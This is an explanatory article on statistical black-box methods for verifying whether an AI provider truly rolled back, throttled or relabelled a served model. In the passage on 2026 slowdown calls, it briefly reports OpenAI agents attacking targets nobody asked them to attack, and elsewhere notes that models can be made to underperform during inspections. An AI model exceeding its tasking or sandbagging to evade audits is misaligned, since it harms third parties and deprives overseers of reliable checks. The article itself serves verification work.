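# Using Black-Box Fingerprinting to Check Whether an AI Model Was Rolled Back or Throttled

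## What a rollback or throttling claim asserts and what an outsider can observe

Black-box fingerprinting means identifying the language model behind an online service from what the service sends back. An investigator with black-box access can send requests and read replies, but cannot see the model's internal numbers or the machines that run it. Much of the research began with customers' worry that they might not be getting the model they paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied providers that advertise one model and quietly serve a cheaper one, which they have reason to do because large models are expensive to run. The same methods are relevant when a company or government claims to have weakened a model already in public use.

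Suppose a company announces that its service has gone back to last spring's model. A rival that has promised to do the same wants to check this, but has only an ordinary customer account. The company is making three claims: the model changed, it changed to the spring version, and the company gave up some capability as a result. Each claim can be true without the next, because the company might have switched to some other model, or the spring version might be almost as capable as the one it replaced.

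### How a service produces a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next step. Because of the random draw, the same model can answer the same question in different ways, so two differing replies are not evidence that anyone changed the model. An auditor has to compare collections of replies rather than individual ones.

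Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model asked to pick a number from one to ten gives "seven" a probability of 60 percent, "three" 30 percent and "four" 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at a temperature of 2, about 47, 33 and 19 percent. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

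Customers reach a model's weights through several layers. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a model under a stated name. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of the weights. Some model names always refer to the same snapshot, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a different one. A router is software that decides which of several models answers a request. The wrapper is everything around the weights that shapes a reply: the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the customer's text), filters, sampling settings such as temperature, and the serving software. Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and computation but slightly changes the model's output probabilities.

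A rollback replaces the served snapshot with an earlier one. Throttling deliberately lowers what a served model can do by using smaller or compressed weights, reducing the reasoning before each answer, or diverting requests to a weaker model. The term does not here include limits on how many requests a customer may send. Relabelling changes the stated name or version while the provider keeps serving the same model.

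### What may lie behind the announcement

At least five different arrangements are compatible with the company's statement that it has gone back to the spring model.

| What the endpoint serves | Did the weights change? | Are they the spring version? | Did customers lose capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last spring's snapshot (a true rollback) | Yes | Yes | As far as the spring model was weaker |
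| The current snapshot under the spring name (relabelling) | No | No | No |
| A third model, such as a smaller or quantized one | Yes | No | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| The current snapshot in a more restrictive wrapper | No | No | Some, and the provider can restore it at will |
| The spring snapshot for some requests and another model for the rest | For some requests | For some requests | Depends on the share and on which requests |

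According to Cai and colleagues, the third model could be a smaller member of the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant (the same model after further training) or a model from another family. They also point out that a substitution can be innocent, as when a provider under heavy load sends requests to a less busy variant.

A dishonest provider in the commercial setting passes off a weak model as a strong one, whereas a company faking a rollback passes off a strong model as a weak one. A fake rollback is harder for an auditor to detect in one respect, because a provider can instruct a strong model to underperform during an inspection but can't make a weak model solve problems beyond its ability.

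A more restrictive wrapper is a real but shallow form of throttling, because it changes what customers receive while the stronger weights stay in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool from high to medium for about five weeks in spring 2026, according to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An older snapshot is also not always less useful. The same blogger went back to an earlier Claude model because its successor had stopped following instructions.

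Split traffic has a simple mathematical form. Write $P_{old}(y|x)$ for the probability that the spring model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{other}(y|x)$ for the same probability under the other model. If a router sends a share $p$ of requests to the spring model at random, the customer sees

$$P_{mixed}(y|x) = p \cdot P_{old}(y|x) + (1-p) \cdot P_{other}(y|x).$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the mixture becomes almost indistinguishable from the honest service. Cai and colleagues add that the provider need not route queries at random. A provider that recognizes typical audit questions can send those to the promised model and everything else to a different one.

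### What a caller can observe

An outsider can always read the text of the replies, but any description of the model itself in that text is poor evidence. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models to identify themselves, the replies gave a family and a developer but no specific version. Direct questions about size or quantization got a correct answer less than 5 percent of the time. When a system prompt told the models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, they generally gave that identity.

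A caller can also measure the delay before the first token arrives and the speed at which the rest follow. Both depend on the model's size and the hardware, but also on network distance and how many other customers are waiting. Replies usually include token counts because providers bill by them. These counts can reveal a change in how a service splits text into tokens or in how much a model reasons before it answers.

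Some endpoints also report log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose and sometimes to other likely tokens. These give the caller far more information than the text alone because they show how likely each chosen token was. Seven of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned log probabilities in some form, with OpenAI and DeepSeek returning them for up to twenty candidate tokens. The other four, including Anthropic, returned none. Providers can also withdraw information later. After researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full set of token scores through a setting that let callers favor particular tokens, several large providers removed or restricted the setting.

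Finally, an outsider can observe metadata, such as the model name in the reply and, at some endpoints, a code for the serving configuration. The provider writes these fields, so they record its claim but cannot corroborate it. They are still worth keeping, because an unannounced change to the configuration code gives the auditor a date to investigate.

### How a statistical test decides

An auditor who has replies from the spring model and from today's endpoint needs a way to tell a real difference from random variation. The usual tool is an equality test, which checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. It starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may lead the auditor to reject. For Cai and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, meaning that for every prompt of the kind under test, the endpoint gives each possible reply with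 the same probability as the advertised model. The alternative hypothesis is that the probabilities differ for at least some prompts. In a rollback audit, the spring snapshot takes the place of the advertised model.

In the earlier example, the auditor asks the model for a number from one to ten. In April the auditor sent this request eight times and got "seven" in seven replies. Today, with the same wording and settings, the auditor sends it eight times and gets "seven" twice. The auditor then has to work out whether chance alone could produce that drop.

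A permutation test checks this by shuffling the labels. If the same model produced all sixteen replies, the labels "April" and "today" carry no information, and every division of the replies into two groups of eight was equally likely. Of the 12,870 possible divisions, 522 produce groups that differ by five or more sevens in either direction. The p-value is therefore 522/12,870, or about 0.041. This is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Auditors commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so here they would conclude that something had changed. Larger samples have too many divisions to list, so a computer draws random shuffles instead. Cai and colleagues used 1,000 for each p-value.

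The threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is how often a test indicates a difference when the model is the same. At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor will wrongly accuse an honest provider in up to one test in twenty, and an auditor who repeats the test daily for a month may well raise a false alarm.

Power is how often a test reports a difference when the model has changed, and it depends heavily on sample size. Suppose the spring model picks "seven" 85 percent of the time and the current model 25 percent, a very large difference. With eight replies from each side, only a gap of five or more clears the threshold, which happens in about 60 percent of audits. The test would miss a relabelled model in the other 40 percent. If a router instead sends nine requests in ten to the spring model and the rest to the current one, the endpoint picks "seven" 79 percent of the time. By the standard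 approximation, the auditor then needs about 640 replies from each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from 85 percent. Practical tests use many prompts and whole replies instead of one number, but their power depends on sample size in the same way.

Statistical power deserves more attention in a rollback audit than it usually gets, because the null hypothesis is the company's own claim that the model is unchanged. A test with low power will nearly always fail to reject that claim, even when it is false. Cai and colleagues compared the text of full-precision models with that of quantized copies, using a threshold of 0.05. For the smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. The test therefore flagged altered models scarcely more often than unaltered ones, so a pass would have been almost no evidence that a model was unchanged.

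A rejection is evidence that the service changed, but not necessarily the weights, because the test compares the weights and wrapper together. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of "seven" replies from 60 to 78 percent without changing the weights, and a test with enough replies would detect that difference. An auditor therefore needs a reference sample of outputs from a known model under recorded conditions. Anyone can produce one for a model with public weights by running it themselves. For a closed model, the auditor depends on the provider's endpoint, and if the provider has withdrawn the spring version, the auditor needs replies that somebody saved in the spring.

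### The 2026 calls to slow down

Rollback and throttling claims matter more now that the heads of the leading laboratories have begun to call for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues summarize and partly accept the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. What pacing would involve remains unsettled, and IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, calls the term vague.

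However a company slows down, it loses ground if it does so alone, and a company that only promises to slow down gains on those that do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from this problem, which applies to states as much as to companies. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a "very substantial" delay among companies rarely more than a few months apart. No party wants to accept such a delay on trust, so Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

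Amodei wants verification to happen mainly inside the companies. In the September essay, he described embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, as the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. It also proposes a law that would require them, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving AI systems, and pacing of the frontier.

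The critic at Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The critic also finds nobody named to check Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable, but concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Some delay therefore probably happened, but outsiders have only the company's word for how long it was and whether the 14-day rule is followed.

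Black-box fingerprinting cannot settle either point, because outsiders cannot query a training run or an internal research project. **A test of a public endpoint yields evidence only about that endpoint at the time of the test.** The provider may serve a different model to large customers or to its own staff. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that significantly exceed their public ones. A company in that position could truthfully say it had returned its customers to an earlier model while still using its strongest one internally.

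## Recording an endpoint over time and dating a change

An audit of a public endpoint depends on records made before the company announced anything. Once the provider retires a closed model, nobody can collect records from it. Anyone can rerun a model with public weights, but the rerun won't exactly reproduce the provider's wrapper and servers.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that safety audits have the same problem. It calls a finding "unbound" when nobody can later tell from the model's name which system the finding described. For example, an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Someone sampling the endpoint weekly could have missed the whole episode.

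### What to record

The auditor starts with a fixed set of prompts and sends them in exactly the same wording every time. Each prompt needs many saved replies. It is better to keep the full text than a summary, since a better test may exist by the time anyone needs the record. Alongside each reply, the auditor stores:

- the settings, including temperature, length limit, system prompt and any random seed;
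- the date and time, the account and the region;
- the stated model name, any other metadata, and log probabilities where the endpoint returns them;
- the delay before the first token, the total response time and the token counts.

The baseline should also include scores on a fixed set of tasks, so that a later claim of lost capability can be checked against them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used such scores in 2023 to show that GPT-4's behavior had shifted within months. But collecting them often is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. It is more realistic to run the tasks occasionally and cheaper checks frequently.

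The auditor should record baselines at different hours and on different days, because the same model can behave slightly differently from hour to hour. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. Even at a temperature of zero, a busy server may therefore give a different reply from a quiet one. The auditor should then test the baselines against each other. If far more than one pair in twenty differ at a threshold of 0.05, the test's false-positive rate on that endpoint is above 5%, and the auditor needs a stricter threshold.

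Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend splitting the prompts into a public set, which lets others repeat the check, and a private set that the provider can't prepare for. The baseline has to include both sets, since nobody can run new prompts on a retired model. The auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the files (a short code that changes if anyone edits them) on the day of recording, and use it later to prove that the record is older than the company's claim.

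### Why the provider's own codes are not enough

Some providers return a code with each reply. OpenAI's code, the system_fingerprint field, is meant to identify the configuration that handled the request, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of a change. Ristea and Mavroudis tested the field between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent one prompt to six model names in runs of 100 requests, always from the same account, with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which developers and auditors generally treat as fixed. They collected 11,600 observations for each name, or 69,600 in total.

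| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | 19% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of November 2024 | 15% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of August 2024 | 10% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, alias | 10% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, snapshot of April 2025 | 8% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, alias | 7% | 223 |

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, dated or not, led to a stable configuration. A configuration includes the hardware and serving software as well as the weights, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. The results therefore can't show whether OpenAI altered the weights of any dated snapshot.

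The codes are also a poor guide to whether replies will agree. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found 19 codes at OpenAI in one day of testing. Pairs of replies with the same code agreed at a rate of 0.854, and pairs with different codes at 0.884. DeepSeek returned the same code throughout, which gave the build, quantization and date, but its replies agreed fully only 88 percent of the time. Mistral and Qwen left the code field empty.

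An auditor therefore can't prove whether the model changed by checking whether the code did. On an endpoint with 223 codes, a new one might appear on any day. A change in the whole set of codes would be stronger evidence. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. If OpenAI redirected the alias to another snapshot, nearly all of its codes would presumably change together. But OpenAI controls the field, has marked it as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

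Documentation can have the same weakness. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one customers receive.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Without reliable labels, the auditor has to test the outputs, and dating a change means testing them again and again. At a threshold of 0.05, hourly tests of an unchanged endpoint would give about 438 false alarms a year. The standard solution, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, is to treat the whole series as one test. After each new observation $Z_t$, the monitor computes a statistic $W_t$ from the data so far. It raises an alarm at the first time $\tau$ when the statistic exceeds a threshold $b$:

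$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay between the change and the alarm. To date the change, the auditor therefore has to look back through the stored samples to see when the outputs shifted. Samples taken a day apart can date a change to within a day at best.

### Log probability tracking

The cheapest of three recent monitoring methods needs only one token per request. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These values fluctuate a little between identical requests because of the servers, so the monitor averages each token's log probability over a number of requests from each of two periods. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average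 size of the shift,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens in the lists, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Suppose a token's average log probability falls from −0.50 to −0.56, so its probability falls from about 61 to 57 percent. An auditor who sees only the chosen tokens would need roughly 3,000 replies from each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With log probabilities, the auditor can measure the drop directly and needs only enough requests to average out server noise. Chauvin and colleagues used ten requests from each side of the comparison in their controlled tests.

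Those tests used TinyChange, a benchmark that Chauvin and colleagues built to find the smallest change each method can detect. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which produced 290 variants. They also mixed their prompts with simulated customer traffic to reproduce server noise.

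Log probability tracking was compared with repeated algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer replies using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Each method's score was its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that it finds a larger difference between the original and an altered model than between two samples of the original. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

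| Method | Average AUC | Smallest deletion of weights detected with an AUC of at least 0.9 | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, one update from one conversation. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. The confidence intervals for log probability tracking overlap with those for the algebra questions, so the clearest advantages of tracking are its lower price and its sensitivity to the smallest changes.

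Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the token labels changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

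The live monitor was much less sensitive than the laboratory version. To avoid false alarms, it compared each day's samples with the previous day's and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, which is almost certainly far more than one fine-tuning step would cause. The live results are therefore weak evidence about whether small updates occurred.

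The monitor found no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which later returned 129 different codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's test. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that a provider can change configurations constantly without large effects on the outputs. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this much variation defeats methods that use output distributions as a proxy for the model. Their evidence is indirect, because they analyzed the codes and not the replies.

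The main limitation of log probability tracking is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

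### B3IT

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for detecting changes in endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the reply. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and make the model choose one token nearly every time.

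The reason lies in how temperature works. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before the software converts the scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the logits are equal and an update raises the first by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50 to only 50.2 percent. At 0.01 it rises to 73 percent, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99 percent. If the first token had started with a clear lead, it would have won almost every time at low temperature both before and after the update, and the auditor would have noticed nothing.

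Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ measures how strongly the change in the weights moves the gap between the two logits. When the logits are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter as $T$ falls, so the ratio grows without limit unless the change moves both logits equally and leaves the tie in place, which very few changes do exactly. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

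Exact ties should be rare, but computers round logits to limited precision and server noise can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so many prompts act as ties in practice. To find them, B3IT sends a large number of very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference replies for each of five of these border inputs. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt, or 15 requests in total.

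Three replies to one prompt can mislead, because if two tokens are evenly tied, all three replies will be the same one time in four even when nothing has changed. B3IT therefore computes the total variation distance between the reference replies and the new ones for each of the five prompts, and averages the results. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share.

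On an expanded TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log probability tracking did somewhat better overall.

Chauvin and colleagues also ran B3IT once a day for 23 days on 53 commercial endpoints. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met that rule, and one of those changes has a public explanation. On 29 January, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B, according to its changelog. The weights changed while the model name stayed the same, and B3IT detected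 the change from the text alone. The four-day rule made the result more reliable but delayed any alarm by several days.

In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 percent. They found some for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic's own endpoint, which is useful because Anthropic returns no log probabilities, but none for the same model on Amazon's service. A service that hides the model's reasoning can block the method, because the caller never sees the first token the model wrote.

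An auditor could save the spring model's border inputs and try them again after the announced rollback. If the old ties came back, that would be some evidence for the old weights, but their absence would mean little, because a change of server can apparently break many ties by itself. A border input on one endpoint was only 2.4 times as likely as another prompt to be a border input on a different provider's endpoint for the same model.

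### Stability Monitor

B3IT needs a new set of border inputs for each endpoint, and often another set after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a fixed set of ordinary prompts that works for any model. The paper's system, Stability Monitor, takes a fingerprint every few hours. Each fingerprint consists of 800 replies of only a few tokens each, spread over the prompts. Software converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.

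The monitor compares two fingerprints by their energy distance. For one prompt, let $X$ and $X'$ be embeddings of two replies from the baseline, and $Y$ and $Y'$ embeddings of two replies from today. The energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over replies. If both sets come from the same distribution, replies from different periods are on average as far apart as replies from the same period, and the result is zero. The monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to obtain a p-value.

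Stability Monitor then uses a technique based on e-values to combine the p-values. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. In a properly constructed series, the accumulated value has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 if nothing has changed, however long monitoring continues. When the evidence passes a set threshold, Stability Monitor records a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline. Until then, it compares every fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline would distort every comparison.

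Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing one thing at a time on a server of their own. In their examples, they:

- replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model;
- replaced Qwen2.5-0.5B with the newer Qwen3-0.6B;
- switched the serving software from vLLM to Transformers;
- quantized a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 to 8 bits;
- lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The monitor detected the first four types of change at the next hourly fingerprint. The small change in temperature took 18 fingerprints to detect. The monitor raised one alarm for each change and no others. These results are encouraging, but Leshin and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate or the statistical power over many trials. Switching the serving software also set off the alarm as quickly as switching to a completely different model did.

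The same difficulty appeared on commercial endpoints. In November 2025 the monitor followed Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several providers. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no change, while at DeepInfra nearly every fingerprint set off an alarm. An auditor can't date a change on an endpoint that varies this much. In December the monitor reported a change at another provider, Parasail. Staff there confirmed the change and said they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

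### What a date can prove

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on the very day that the company says it restored the spring model. Coincidence is not the main worry. At the rate of 0.86 suspected changes per year in the log probability study, an unrelated change would fall on a given day only about once in 400 cases. But a company faking a rollback would probably change something that day too. A different model, a quantized copy or a more restrictive wrapper could each set off the alarm. So could a relabelled model, if the company edited the system prompt to say that it was the spring version. **An alarm on the right day is therefore only weak support for the company's claim.**

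If the company says it replaced the weights but the monitor detects no change, the evidence against the company's claim can be much stronger. Suppose the monitor detects 95 percent of real replacements and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of comparable periods without one. It will detect no change in 5 percent of cases with a replacement and 99 percent of cases without one, so this result is about 20 times as likely if the claim is false. If the monitor detects only 30 percent of replacements, the ratio drops to about 1.4 and the result is very weak evidence.

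The published tests didn't measure this detection rate for a large closed model, since the controlled experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. An auditor can estimate it in advance by collecting replies from two dated snapshots while both are available and checking how often the monitor tells them apart. The estimate won't apply if the provider moves customers to the old model gradually. A monitor that compares each day with the day before may miss a slow transition, whereas one with a fixed baseline should eventually detect it. The monitor also won't detect a switch the provider made before the baseline was recorded.

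A highly sensitive monitor can raise a false alarm during routine server maintenance. To reduce this risk, the auditor can monitor several of the provider's endpoints together. If they all shift within the same hour, a general server update is more likely than a rollback of one model. The auditor can also raise the alarm threshold until ordinary maintenance stays below it, then check that a switch between two known snapshots still exceeds it. Two snapshots months apart normally differ by far more than one step of fine-tuning, so a monitor for rollbacks can usually use the higher threshold. A monitor for quantization could miss changes at that threshold, because quantization may affect the outputs no more than a hardware change does.

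## Testing an endpoint against samples of the old and new versions

A monitor can show when a change happened, but the auditor still has to find out which model is running now. In a rollback audit, the two obvious candidates are the old version, which the company says it has restored, and the new version, which it says it has withdrawn. If the auditor saved replies from both, they can send the same prompts to the endpoint and compare its replies with each saved set.

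| | No difference found from the new version | Different from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| No difference found from the old version | The test is too weak to tell | Consistent with a rollback |
| Different from the old version | Consistent with relabelling | A third model, a changed wrapper or split traffic |

An honest company hopes for the top-right result, which is consistent with a rollback but doesn't prove one. A lightly quantized copy of the old model could also produce it, as could a service that sends a few requests to a different model.

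The bottom-left result is the most damaging to the company. A new system prompt could make the old model's replies differ from the ones saved in spring, but it is very unlikely to make them match the new model's by accident.

The bottom-right result is hard to interpret, and an honest company could easily get it. The company may have restored the spring weights on servers whose software and system prompt have since changed, and new serving software alone can set off an alarm.

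If the endpoint seems to match both versions, the test can't distinguish them. The auditor can check for this before sending the endpoint any requests by running the test on the two saved samples. If the test finds no difference, the auditor needs more replies or a better test.

### Model Equality Testing

These comparisons usually start with the test that *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents for customers of commercial endpoints. The test takes a sample of replies from a reference model, with distribution $P$, and another from an endpoint, with distribution $Q$, and tests the null hypothesis that $P = Q$.

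The difficulty is the number of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and replies of 50 tokens, two samples from the same model may not have a single reply in common. A test that only counts identical replies therefore has almost nothing to work with. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two replies are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between the samples:

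$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two replies from the reference model, and $w$ and $w'$ are two replies from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. The test averages the result over the prompts. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

The kernel that worked best is a simple one based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. The kernel counts the positions at which they agree:

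$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and the term for each position is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The software first fills up shorter replies with a special blank token.

Suppose a prompt produces only three replies: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "a dog ran". If each word counts as one token, the first two replies match in two positions, the last two match in one, and the first and last match in none. Each reply matches itself in all three positions. In spring, the auditor saved "the cat sat" twice and "the cat ran" once. Today the endpoint returns "the cat ran" once and "a dog ran" twice.

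- The three pairs within the spring sample score 3, 2 and 2, an average of 7/3.
- The three pairs within today's sample score 3, 1 and 1, an average of 5/3.
- The nine pairs that take one reply from each sample score 9 in total, an average of 1.

The estimated MMD is 7/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 1 = 2. The auditor can use a permutation test to find out whether 2 is large. There are 20 ways to divide the six replies into two labelled groups of three. Four of them give an MMD of 2 and none gives more, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. The two samples look quite different, but three replies in each are too few to reject the null hypothesis.

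The auditor can also get a p-value by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference model alone, computing their MMD, and counting how often it reaches the value observed for the endpoint. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs for most of their results. This method needs many reference replies, which the auditor can generate if the weights are public. If the model is closed and the provider has retired it, the auditor usually has to use permutation instead. Gao and colleagues repeated part of their work with permutation and found similar power.

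The Hamming kernel can miss differences between models because it only compares how often each token appears in each position. Suppose one model answers "red cat" or "blue dog" with equal probability, and another answers "red dog" or "blue cat" with equal probability. Both use "red" half the time in the first position and "cat" half the time in the second, so their MMD is zero, and collecting more replies would not help tell them apart. Real models seldom differ only in how they combine tokens, but an MMD of zero does not prove that two models are the same.

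### How well it separates models

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five Llama and Mistral models. The reference was each model at full 32-bit precision (fp32). The alternatives were copies quantized to 16, 8 or 4 bits, and a copy with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. Each test used 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Replies were up to 50 tokens long, generated at a temperature of 1. Each of the two samples being compared contained an average of ten replies per prompt, or 250 replies per sample.

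At a threshold of 0.05, the median power was 77.4 percent. The test seldom detected the 16-bit copy (fp16), and detection improved only slowly with more replies. This matters little for throttling, because providers commonly serve models at 16 bits. Results for the other copies depended heavily on the model. The test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B every time, but an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time.

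Those tests compared tokens, but many endpoints return only text, and different models divide text into different tokens. To compare models in general, Gao and colleagues therefore compared replies character by character, up to about 1,000 characters. They used each of the five models as a reference and tested it against the other four and eight more models, including five from OpenAI. For nearly every pair of models, the test detected the swap 100 percent of the time. The exceptions were all between Llama models.

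| Reference sample | Model actually served | How often the test found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | 83% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Llama-3 70B | 89% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Llama-3.1 8B | 53% |

**This is the most important result in the paper for a rollback audit, because the old and new versions of a model are usually closely related.** Suppose a company went back from Llama-3.1 8B to Llama-3 8B. The test would find a difference from the new version 76 percent of the time, and would wrongly find one from the old version about 5 percent of the time. The audit would therefore reach the top-right cell in only 71 to 76 percent of cases. If the company had merely relabelled the new model, the comparison with the old version would fail to find a difference 17 percent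 of the time.

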